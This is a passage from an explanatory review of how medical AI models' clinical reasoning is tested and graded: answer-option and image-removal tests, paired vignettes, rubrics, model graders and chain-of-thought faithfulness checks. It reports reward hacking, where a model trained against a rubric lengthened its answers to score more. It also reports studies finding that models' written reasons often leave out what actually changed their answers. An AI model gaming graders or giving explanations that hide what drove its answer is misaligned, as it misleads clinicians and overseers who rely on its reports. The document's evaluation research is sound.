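Topol (2026) announced a set of such stress tests, published in *Nature Medicine* in June, which found faulty reasoning, shortcuts and hallucinations in leading models that read both images and text. One test in the preprint used quiz questions that require the picture. GPT-5 answered 66% of them correctly with the picture and 38% without it, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the picture because it usually declined to answer, as a careful doctor would.

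Some of GPT-5's success without pictures came from the list of options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones, its score without pictures fell to 20%, the rate for guessing. Its score with pictures rose to 91%.

A score above 20% does not prove that the model ignores the picture when it has one. The text may contain legitimate clues, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diseases more likely. The quiz is also public, so a model may have seen some of the questions in training. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the original image with one that supported a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%.

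The same idea applies to a written case. Suppose someone cut the embolism vignette down to "A 61-year-old woman had a right knee replacement nine days ago and has come to the emergency department. What is the diagnosis?" An infected wound, a fall or a reaction to a painkiller could have brought her in. A model that confidently answered "pulmonary embolism" would be relying on the answer examiners usually have in mind.

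### Taking away the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers", leaving the clinical evidence unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the clinical reasoning required had not changed.

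That is too strict, because the altered question is harder. A candidate can answer the original by picking the best of several options, but must reject every remaining option in the new version, including any that a reasonable doctor might defend. Examiners also seldom make "none of the above" the right answer, so a test-taker may distrust it. No doctors attempted the altered questions, and some would probably have lost marks too. Still, a drop from 81% to 43% is hard to explain by difficulty alone, and it suggests that Llama often recognised the right option without being able to work out the answer.

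The two models built for extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. An open question such as "what is the diagnosis?" removes this shortcut because it gives no options to recognise.

### Cases built to defeat a habit

People who have learned a method that usually works tend to keep using it when it doesn't, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Farag's cough vignette sets a similar trap. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 multiple-choice questions designed to set such traps. The questions need no more medical knowledge than a new graduate has.

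One patient takes a blood thinner and has become less alert. Doctors learn to suspect bleeding in the brain in such cases and to order a CT scan of the head. But this patient has anencephaly, a birth defect in which most of the brain never forms. The intended answer is to gather more information, on the premise that a patient without a brain cannot bleed into it, so a scan would be pointless. The premise is a little crude, because people born with anencephaly often have some brainstem, but the usual habit clearly conflicts with the decisive fact.

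The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, answered 75% of the questions correctly, and five physicians averaged 66%. Four leading models did not differ significantly from the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, the five best models were reliably right on 55% to 70%. Models without extended reasoning did poorly. Shidara and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their highest effort, so the results suggest that more reasoning helps a model detect when a familiar answer doesn't fit.

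About half of the questions include an option to seek more data, so a model that tends to choose that option might do well without detecting the trap.

### Changing one fact

Paired vignettes avoid that problem. The tester writes two cases that are nearly identical except for a fact that changes the diagnosis, so a model with a fixed habit can get at most one of them right. In one pair from *MedEinst* (2026), both patients have the same long list of symptoms and the same family history, but one has previously had a spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with no injury to explain it) and the other has had a deep vein thrombosis. The earlier collapsed lung makes another one more likely, while the earlier clot points towards a pulmonary embolism.

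*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the care of mothers and children. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases in the voice of a patient or parent. One begins with a ten-day-old baby, born at 37 weeks with a traditional birth attendant, who is refusing to eat. To make the second case in each pair, the clinicians changed as little of the first as they could, such as a symptom, its severity or its timing.

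| Model | First case right | Both cases right | Second case wrong, when the first was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |

Adewuyi and colleagues call the last column the "Bias Trap Rate". They infer that a model that got the first case right and the second wrong kept its original diagnosis and did not account for the change.

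The researchers' own counts for GPT-4o cast doubt on whether the Bias Trap Rate measures fixation on the first diagnosis. With their full search system, GPT-4o got the first case right in 167 pairs and missed the second in 60 of them (36%). It got the first case wrong in 50 pairs and missed the second in 18 of those (also 36%). Because it missed the second case equally often either way, the rate seems to measure how hard the second cases were, at least for GPT-4o. Fixation could still be common if something else offset it, such as a model being better at diagnosing some diseases than others. Testing for fixation would require counting how many of the wrong second answers repeated the first diagnosis, since the Bias Trap Rate counts any wrong answer.

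A hospital that had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only the first case in each pair would have recorded 82% accuracy without discovering that the model could not tell some pairs apart. In an analysis of 113 failures by an earlier system, the most common problem was overlooking critical information (49%), while false medical facts were much rarer (11%). A reader who checked only whether each statement in an explanation was true would often have missed the fault.

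Testers can also automate the search for damaging changes. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an AI agent that alters open-ended health vignettes to make a model break a rule it had followed before, such as a rule to refer the patient to an emergency department. The agent might add a distracting story, a misleading suggestion or a physiologically impossible detail. All the tested models were fragile. Because the agent designs every change to cause a failure, the results show that weak points exist, but not how often an ordinary patient's account would cause a failure.

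### Twenty-one models and the missing alternatives

A model can also name the right disease at the end of a case after handling the earlier steps badly. Rao, Esmail and colleagues looked for this in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026). They gave 21 models 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. As a model received more of each case, it had to propose a differential diagnosis, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Each model worked through every vignette three times, and medical students graded the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

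The models did best at the final diagnosis. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the research, reports that all the models got it right more than 90% of the time when they had all the information. They did worst at the differential, where the paper reports failure rates "often exceeding 0.80". The press release instead gives a failure rate above 80% for every model.

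Yet Peter Attia MD, a health newsletter, puts accuracy on the differential at around 75%. This figure and the failure rate can both be right because they measure different things. The questions asked models to select all the conditions that applied from a list. Accuracy gives credit for a partly correct selection, while a response counts as a failure unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right in 0.75^6, or about 18%, of its attempts and fail the other 82%.

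A failure could therefore be a list that left out a heart attack, or a good list with one extra disease that was not in the manual. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but their failure rate cannot establish this, because a model that listed too many possibilities would also fail. Brodeur and colleagues' graders, by contrast, gave full credit if the right disease appeared anywhere on a list of any length, so part of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the marking.

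Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) call the result the clearest empirical argument for grading the steps as well as the final answer in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It does show that a correct final answer is weak evidence that the earlier stages were done well. But writing a differential before the test results arrive is a separate task from explaining the final diagnosis, so an incomplete differential is only indirect evidence that the model reached its final answer for bad reasons.

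Rao and colleagues disabled web search and, where possible, reasoning modes to compare the basic models. They say the results are not the best the models could achieve. Models designed for reasoning still did better than the others. No clinicians took the same test, so nobody knows how often a good doctor would produce exactly the manual's list. The vignettes are public, and one student graded each response.

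To summarise the five kinds of question in one number, the researchers devised the PrIME-LLM score. They plot a model's accuracy in each category along five spokes, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With the accuracies *a* to *e* in order around the plot, the score works out as

(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5.

The PrIME-LLM score is meant to penalise uneven performance, but the penalty is tiny. A model that scored 95% in four categories and 60% on differentials would average 88% and get 0.770, while a model that scored 88% in every category would get 0.774. The scores range from 0.64 to 0.78 and look much worse than the overall accuracies of 81% to 90%, mainly because the formula multiplies accuracies together, so even a model with 90% accuracy in every category gets only 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost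 identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The differential results themselves are a better guide to how well a model handles differentials.

### Doctors take shortcuts too

An experienced doctor may recognise shingles at a glance and think of the reasons only when a student asks. If clinicians reach right answers by pattern recognition and justify them afterwards, it seems unfair to fault a model for doing the same.

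Much of this reply is correct. Jiang and colleagues note that the tools for grading trainees' written reasoning assume that the writing meaningfully reflects how they reasoned, and that this assumption was already questionable for humans. The physicians who took Shidara and colleagues' test fell for many of the same traps as the models, and scored only 36% on the questions that most of them missed. None of these experiments graded doctors' explanations alongside the models', though Jin and colleagues say they plan to. So the 35.5% doesn't show that GPT-4V's reasons were worse than a doctor's.

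Doctors' use of pattern recognition does not show that it is safe for them or for a model. It works when the pattern includes the findings that separate one disease from another, and an expert has usually learned some of these by being wrong about real patients. A model may have learned which words tend to appear together in case reports. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that, on a recent prenatal diagnosis exam, language models matched or beat physicians at recalling facts, but even the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 percentage points on clinical vignettes. However, one chief physician is a small sample, and the physicians in Shidara and colleagues' test did no better than the leading models.

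Doctors also have chances to notice that a pattern has misled them. A doctor who suspects shingles can touch the skin, ask another question and see the patient again next week. If a popular model relies on a misleading pattern, it can cause the same mistake in thousands of clinics at once, rather than just among one doctor's patients.

In a fair comparison, doctors and models would answer the same paired vignettes. If good doctors also missed a quarter of the second cases in *MamaBench*, the failures would reflect the difficulty of the cases more than how models reason.

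### Which flaws matter

Graders who count every flaw equally will make a model look worse than it is. They can weigh each error by asking whether it would change the diagnosis or treatment of a plausible patient.

If a model wrote that the woman with the swollen calf had her operation ten days ago instead of nine, the slip would not matter, because the risk of a clot is about the same on both days. Jin and colleagues report a similar error: GPT-4V counted three CT images when there were two. Such a miscount would worry a radiologist if the model were measuring tumours, but it has little bearing on most diagnoses.

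Suppose instead that the model wrote, "Her lungs sound clear, which rules out pneumonia." The diagnosis of embolism would still be right, and the other findings support it, so the error does no harm in this case. But some patients with pneumonia have clear-sounding lungs. If the model applied the same rule to one of them, that patient could go home without antibiotics.

Jin and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4V correctly answered a question about pupils that respond to near objects but not to light. However, it gave no sound reason for excluding the Argyll Robertson pupil, which looks similar but has a very different cause, typically syphilis. This matters because another patient with such pupils might have syphilis and need penicillin.

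Relying on a scan that never took place could harm this woman herself, so the danger can be shown without a hypothetical patient. Omitting a finding can be harmless when the remaining evidence is strong. The embolism answer would still be justified without any mention of her pulse, but the diagnosis in the Still's disease case depended on the rash.

Graders could record this judgement by naming the patient for whom each flaw would matter. That would be more informative than counting the flaws, and it would produce a testable prediction.

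### A study of whether flaws predict mistakes

Savage and colleagues showed that errors in a rationale are more common when the answer is wrong, which can help a doctor decide whether to believe a single answer. A hospital deciding whether to keep using a model needs to know whether, after being right for a flawed reason, the model goes on to make more mistakes with similar patients. None of the experiments described here tested this.

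A study could test whether a model is more likely to fail on similar cases when its explanation for a right answer is flawed. The researchers would give several hundred vignettes to one fixed version of the model. Physicians who did not know how the model did on anything else would grade the explanations for all the right answers and describe the patient for whom each flaw would matter. Other clinicians, who had not seen the explanations, would write two new cases for each vignette, one with different incidental details but the same diagnosis, and one with a decisive fact changed so that the diagnosis changed. The researchers would then compare how often the model failed the new cases after flawed and after sound explanations.

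Difficult diseases might cause both flawed explanations and later errors, which could make the explanations seem more useful for predicting errors than they are. To reduce this problem, the researchers could test several models on the same vignettes. Where one model gave a flawed explanation and another gave a sound one, they could compare the two models' errors on related cases, after adjusting for each model's overall accuracy. They should also check whether the grades predict failures better than simpler measures, such as whether the model gives the same diagnosis each time it is given the original case.

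The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose a fifth of right answers have flawed explanations, and the model fails 40% of the changed cases after a flawed explanation and 25% after a sound one. The study would then need about 500 right answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *MamaBench* already has 217 pairs, so researchers could run a cheap pilot by grading the explanations for the first case in each pair.

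If the failure rates were the same, the hospital could stop paying physicians to read the explanations behind right answers and spend the money on more test cases. If they differed as much as in this example, the hospital could treat flawed explanations as a sign that the model might misdiagnose new patients. The result might also depend on the kind of flaw. False rules might predict failures far better than wrong dates, which might not predict them at all.

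## How to grade written clinical reasoning

Testing whether flawed explanations predict later mistakes requires a method of grading explanations that a second reader could repeat. A doctor or patient judging a single answer also needs such a method. A careful reader without medical training can do much of the procedure below, but will need a good reference source to check the medical claims and a clinician's help with the dangerous alternative diagnoses.

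### A procedure for one answer

Before seeing the response or the reference answer, the grader should read the vignette and write down which findings matter most, which dangerous conditions could explain them, and what a safe answer has to include. Jiang and colleagues ask test-case writers to settle such points in advance, along with the alternative answers they would accept. A grader who reads a fluent response first can come to believe that whatever it left out was unimportant.

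The grader then makes six checks:

1. Look in the vignette for each finding that the response cites. A finding that isn't there is invented, unless the response clearly presents it as a guess.
2. Write out the order of events and compare it with the order the response assumes. A chatbot that blames enalapril for a cough that began before the prescription fails here.
3. List the general medical claims, such as "a clot still in the leg rules out embolism", and look each one up in a guideline or textbook.
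4. Choose the strongest rival to the leading diagnosis and identify the finding that best separates the two. The response should use it.
5. Compare the response with the list of dangerous conditions. It should mention the important ones and give a reason from the case for ranking them lower.
6. Ask which test result would change the conclusion. A response that leaves no room for such a result fails.

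For each check, the grader writes yes or no and copies out the words they based the answer on. Graders agree more often on narrow questions than on broad ratings. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which splitting ratings into yes-or-no questions substantially raised agreement among twelve models that graded text.

### The phantom-scan and thrombosis answers

The phantom-scan answer gives the right diagnosis but cites a CT scan that never took place. The thrombosis answer gives the wrong diagnosis, but its facts and medicine are correct.

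| Check | Phantom-scan answer | Thrombosis answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cited findings are in the case | No: the vignette has no scan | Yes |
| Events are in the right order | No: it assumes a scan has already happened | Yes |
| Medical claims are true | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the finding that separates the rivals | No: without the scan, it has only breathlessness and low oxygen | No: it leaves out the low oxygen and clear lungs |
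| Considers dangerous alternatives | No | Partly: embolism, but not a heart attack or collapsed lung |
| Some result could change the conclusion | No: "The scan settles the diagnosis" | Yes: the ultrasound or the chest scan |

Once the grader crosses out the nonexistent scan, the answer that cited it has almost no argument left. Pneumonia or a heart attack would also explain the remaining evidence, breathlessness and low oxygen, and the answer never mentions the operation or the calf. If the grader noted in advance that a safe answer must arrange chest imaging, it fails on that point too.

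The strongest alternative to a diagnosis of a clot in the leg is a clot that has already reached the lungs. A clot confined to the leg would not lower the woman's oxygen, so a grader can tell without looking up the reference answer that the thrombosis answer probably lists its two diagnoses in the wrong order. The mistake would do her little harm, because that answer recommends an urgent chest scan. The grader would rank it well above the phantom-scan answer.

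### Why the grader should not know the outcome

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more kindly when it turned out well, even if the person who made it could not have known the outcome. A grader who knows that the woman had an embolism may treat the phantom scan as a slip and overlook the missing alternatives, since none of them turned out to be the cause. If her scan had instead shown clear arteries and early pneumonia, the same grader might criticise the sound embolism answer for neglecting pneumonia, even though the answer would not have changed.

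The physicians who graded GPT-4V's explanations of the picture quiz could see the journal's answer, which may have made them lenient towards right answers. If so, flaws in those answers were more common than the 35.5% they reported.

Hiding the diagnosis from graders also makes it harder for them to spot what an explanation overlooked. One solution is for the grader to fix the first set of grades, then read the reference answer and record any newly noticed errors separately. Even after the grader sees the answer, Jiang and colleagues would judge a differential only on the information available when the model wrote it. They would not mark down a defensible list just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't at the top.

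A simple experiment could measure the bias. Researchers would give clinicians the same explanation to grade, tell a random half that the scan confirmed an embolism and the other half that it showed pneumonia, and compare the grades.

### Tools for grading trainees

Medical educators built IDEA (interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives) to assess the notes that students write when they admit a patient. Jiang and colleagues report intraclass correlations between raters of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. These correlations approach 1 when differences in scores come from the notes and 0 when they come from the raters. These moderate values are adequate for giving a student feedback, but not for deciding whether the student passes.

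IDEA doesn't describe what each score should look like. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021) added these descriptions in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* to make Revised-IDEA, which is scored out of 10.

| Part | Points | How a note earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for the main risk factors, the chief complaint, the time course, and precise medical terms that sum up the problem |
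| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Two for an explicit, ranked list; one if the list or its ranking is only implied |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | One for one objective finding, two for two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

Three physicians each rated the same 50 notes, and their agreement was 0.84. All three belonged to the four-person panel that designed the tool and had already discussed their disagreements over 90 other notes, so raters new to the tool might agree less. The panel set the threshold for high quality at 6 points, partly based on the failure rate it would accept. Of 252 notes by hospital trainees, 53% reached that threshold.

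The panel could not see the patients' full charts, so it scored whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. The answer with the phantom scan would therefore earn both points for explaining its leading diagnosis, one for the invented clot and one for the low oxygen. This makes o1's nearly perfect marks on this tool limited evidence that its reasoning was accurate. The trainees did worst on alternative diagnoses, averaging 0.49 points out of 2, and Schaye and colleagues suspect that the trainees spent less time writing these out. A model that always writes out its alternatives can outscore a busy doctor on this scale without being better at diagnosis.

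Teachers use the Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART) to rate trainees who present a patient aloud. They rate how purposefully the trainee gathered information, summarised the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses and chose tests, and whether the trainee reflected on their own thinking. ART covers information gathering and the choice of tests, which Revised-IDEA does not, but it has no separate score for factual accuracy. The rating for reflection depends on the speaker being sincere, and a model can write "I may be focusing too much on the surgery" whether or not that describes anything it did. Jiang and colleagues report that trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement with a later version of ART. None of these tools measures how far a new finding should shift a diagnosis, which is the purpose of the Script Concordance Test.

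### Tools for grading models

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built MedR-Bench from 1,453 published case reports. A grading program based on GPT-4o splits a model's explanation into steps and sets aside those that only restate the case, repeat an earlier conclusion or have no bearing on the decision. For each remaining step, it searches the web and checks the step against the top three pages. It then measures completeness, the share of the case report's own reasoning steps that the explanation includes, as Wu and colleagues did with recall. The other two scores are:

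efficiency = steps that add something / all steps

factuality = correct steps / steps that add something

Newer models have overtaken the ones they tested, which date from late 2024 and early 2025, but the scores still show why one number is not enough to grade reasoning. When asked for a diagnosis with all the test results available, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 98% for factuality and 83% for completeness. Qwen-QwQ, which wrote more, scored nearly as well for completeness (80%), but only 84% of its useful steps were correct. Neither score would reliably catch the phantom scan, because the factuality check compares each step with web pages instead of the patient's record.

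*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions for which medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps. A model's reasoning score is the share of those steps that its explanation supports. OpenAI's o3 chose the right answer most often (69%), but experts gave the highest reasoning score to MedGemma-27B, a small open model that was right on only 38%. This could mean that o3 often guesses well, or that its explanations are brief and lose marks for every step they leave out.

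HealthBench covers a much wider range of medical questions. It contains 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians helped to develop (Ismail, Chen and Merali, *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, 2026). The criteria carry different weights, and some deduct points for harmful content. When OpenAI released the test in 2025, the best model scored 32% on the hardest 1,000 conversations. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without extended reasoning and after an adjustment for length. HealthBench grades the reply a user receives, so a reply can score well without showing how the model reached its diagnosis.

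Ismail and colleagues wrote a more demanding rubric for five scenarios, with 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. In one scenario, all three accepted an admission diagnosis of heart failure. They missed that a blood marker of heart strain had since fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload.

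This is weak evidence of a general "inversion of clinical priority", as the researchers call it. Only ten criteria had a weight of 1, and the models did no better on criteria of middling weight than on critical ones. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%. One scenario, about a woman with asthma, a twin pregnancy and dangerously high blood pressure, accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. The published counts imply that, on the other four scenarios, each model met at least 43% of the critical criteria and Claude met at least 57%. These rates are still worrying because omitting a critical point could harm a patient.

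The rubric that Jiang and colleagues proposed in September 2026 comes closest to the six checks. It scores seven domains from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, uncertainty, safety, communication and the handling of time. Graders record each underlying error only once, even if it lowers several scores. They also distinguish a question that does not apply from one they cannot judge. The invented scan would limit the accuracy score to 2, the level for plausible fabrications, or to 1 if the grader thought it could directly harm the patient. The rubric does not supply the medical content, so each case still needs its own list of required findings and dangerous omissions.

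### Checking claims against quotations

Looking up medical claims is the slowest part of the procedure, and a model can help by quoting its sources. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked them 222 invented clinical questions, and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation.

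Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. GPT-5-mini did best, at 78%. Most failures involved details that the quotation did not cover. For example, Claude wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but quoted a passage that recommends the aspirin without giving a starting date.

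Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the model had read. When another model searched those sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85%. Many of the details missing from the original quotations therefore did match the guideline, but a reader who checked only those quotations could not tell. Even a fully supported claim may be wrong, because the guideline itself may be out of date.

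The same method could make the first check easier. If a user asks the model to quote the vignette for every finding it relies on, a text search will show whether the quoted words are there. If the model invents a CT scan, for example, the search won't find a sentence in this vignette that reports one.

### Grading by another model

Grading explanations for MedThink-Bench took experts about 62 hours and GPT-4o-mini 52 minutes. A grading model typically receives the question, the response and one criterion, and marks whether the response meets it. A program then adds up the results.

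A model's grades agree much better with experts' grades when it has criteria to check against. With the experts' steps, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87. Without the steps, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.27 and the scores were far too high: models that experts scored between 0.45 and 0.76 all received at least 0.82. *LiveMedBench* (2026) similarly reports a correlation with physicians' scores of 0.54 for grading by separate criteria and 0.26 for a model's overall judgement. Someone who pastes an answer into a second chatbot and asks whether the reasoning is sound is using the weaker method, grading without criteria.

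Even a high correlation does not mean that the graders agree. Suppose physicians give three explanations 40, 50 and 60 points out of 100, and a model gives them 80, 85 and 90. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's scores are 30 to 40 points too high. A developer could use the model's scores to rank the explanations, but a doctor could not use them to judge whether one of the explanations is good enough.

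Counting how often two graders reach the same verdict is more direct, but some of those matches will be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.756 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.51. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 grading models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

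Ismail and colleagues report that three grading models matched the experts on 93% to 95% of criteria, but they do not report kappa. The responses met only 38% of the criteria, so a grader that always answered "not met" would have matched the experts 62% of the time. If the models marked criteria as met about as often as the experts did, kappa would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89, still very good. However, clinicians reconsidered any criterion on which at least two of the models disagreed with them. If agreement was measured after this review, the review may have raised it by bringing the experts' verdicts closer to the models'.

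*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, points out that when most responses meet most criteria, a grader that marks everything as "met" will look accurate. The assistant's developers therefore checked separately how often each grading model recognised a criterion that physicians had marked as unmet. Consistency can also mislead. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a model that always picks whichever answer comes first will repeat its verdicts perfectly but be useless as a judge.

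Disagreements among physicians limit how well any grader can do. *JHealthBench-L* reports agreement of about 0.67 between models and physicians and 0.73 among physicians, on a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and on which guessing scores about 0.5. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared grading models with 135 physicians, reports averages of 0.76 to 0.78. Its hard cases were often plausible responses that left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. A grader has to decide whether an implied warning is enough, which it may not be for a patient at home.

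A model that agrees with human graders on one task may not agree with them on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human graders when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 once researchers altered the concepts. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a grading model against physicians separately for each criterion, and cites a comparison in which pooling several models' verdicts helped only a little. A hospital might find that it can let a model check whether cited findings are in the case, but needs a clinician to judge whether a diagnosis was safe to reject.

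### Length, polish and dangerous omissions

Critics object that rubrics reward long, well-written answers. Li raised this objection to the marking of o1's management plans. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training against a rubric. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with criteria that required something to be absent.

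Length does not always cause the higher score, though. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but a model that wrote about 520 characters per answer did no better on average than one that wrote 230. The graders seem to have rewarded the points an answer covered, and longer answers usually covered more. These answers were much shorter than a typical clinical explanation, which has more room for padding.

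One remedy is to deduct marks for length. HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinicians' questions, uses the formula

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000).

Each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about three points out of 100. Developers can also adjust answer length to suit this penalty. *MDIA* (2026) instructed its diagnostic system to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789. That reduction alone raises the score by 4.7 points, even if the content is no better. *MDIA* also reports that answers below 2,000 characters scored worst, because they dropped required content. Jiang and colleagues set no fixed limit and mark down only repetition or irrelevant material that gets in the reader's way.

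Adding up points creates a more serious problem, because many trivial successes can offset a dangerous omission. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives zero to any response that contains a safety-critical error. Good style then can't make up for a lethal drug dose, but one disputed criterion can reduce an otherwise excellent answer's score to zero. In the scenario about the pregnant woman with asthma, the models rejected the drug labetalol outright, while the experts wanted them to weigh its benefits against the risk to her breathing. Some clinicians might consider the models' caution acceptable. Jiang and colleagues report safety errors as a separate flag and keep the other scores, so readers can see both. They also require the case's authors to define those errors before anyone reads a response.

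Blinding can reduce the influence of reputation and presentation. The organiser can remove the models' names, shuffle the responses and avoid using a model to grade responses from its own developer's models. Fluent writing is harder to hide, and it is a poor guide to substance. The three models that Ismail and colleagues tested met every criterion for style but only 28% to 42% of those for reasoning. Before grading, a colleague could copy each claim onto its own line, without headings or linking phrases. They would need to keep words such as "may" and "probably", since removing them would turn a cautious inference into a false statement. The list would make invented findings easier to spot, such as "CT scan shows a clot" when the vignette reports no such result.

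## Whether the written reasons produced the answer

Checking every line of the sound embolism answer shows that its argument holds up, but not whether that argument led the model to the diagnosis. This matters for the next patient, because a doctor who believes the model relied on the calf findings will expect it to rate embolism as less likely when a breathless patient has normal legs.

Researchers often assume that a model's written reasons, or chain of thought, show how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 papers on chain of thought by what they claimed about it. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 built a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

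### Four ways to test an explanation from outside

Outsiders can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial model, so they change the prompt or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to Barez and colleagues, two groups made this approach well known in 2023. Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought. When they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, the model still answered 12.

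Testers of medical models now use four methods:

- They use erasure, deleting a finding that the explanation cites and asking the question again.
- They alter the written chain, for example by cutting it off halfway or removing a step, and have the model continue from there to an answer.
- They change a clinical detail, such as the patient's age or the severity of a symptom, and check whether the new reasoning takes account of it.
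- They add a hint, such as "the correct answer is B". If the model switches to B and its explanation mentions only the patient's findings, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

These methods resemble the tests that remove images or answer options to expose shortcuts, but here the tester compares the model's behaviour with its explanation.

### Deleting the evidence an explanation cites

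*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and had to quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. On average, the answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time.

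Jiang and colleagues, who call faithfulness the clearest gap in current grading methods, describe this as the share of reasoning steps that are causal. But the test removed evidence from the question and let the model reason again, so it measures how much the answer depends on each piece of evidence. It provides little information about whether the model needed the written steps.

In Afolabi and colleagues' tests, deleting evidence lost the models more right answers than it gained them, as one would expect if they were using that evidence. GPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Deletions spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, so GPT-5 lost about 4.6 right answers per 100 questions and gained 2.5. By the same arithmetic, Claude lost 9.5 and gained 2.0, and Gemini lost 8.0 and gained 2.4. The researchers take the higher correction rate as a sign that the models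 made up their reasons afterwards, but the two rates are percentages of very different totals.

Bolla and colleagues ran their own deletion test, on the clinical concepts that a model cites, with six models and 150 MedQA questions. They score each answer as

causal faithfulness = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts.

The average was 23.3%. Right answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). The researchers call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them later.

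Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol abuse. GPT-4o-mini had to choose what doctors would most likely find next, and it picked a low level of parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome. It cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features or the mother's substance use. It changed when they removed any of the other three, for a score of 3/5, or 0.6.

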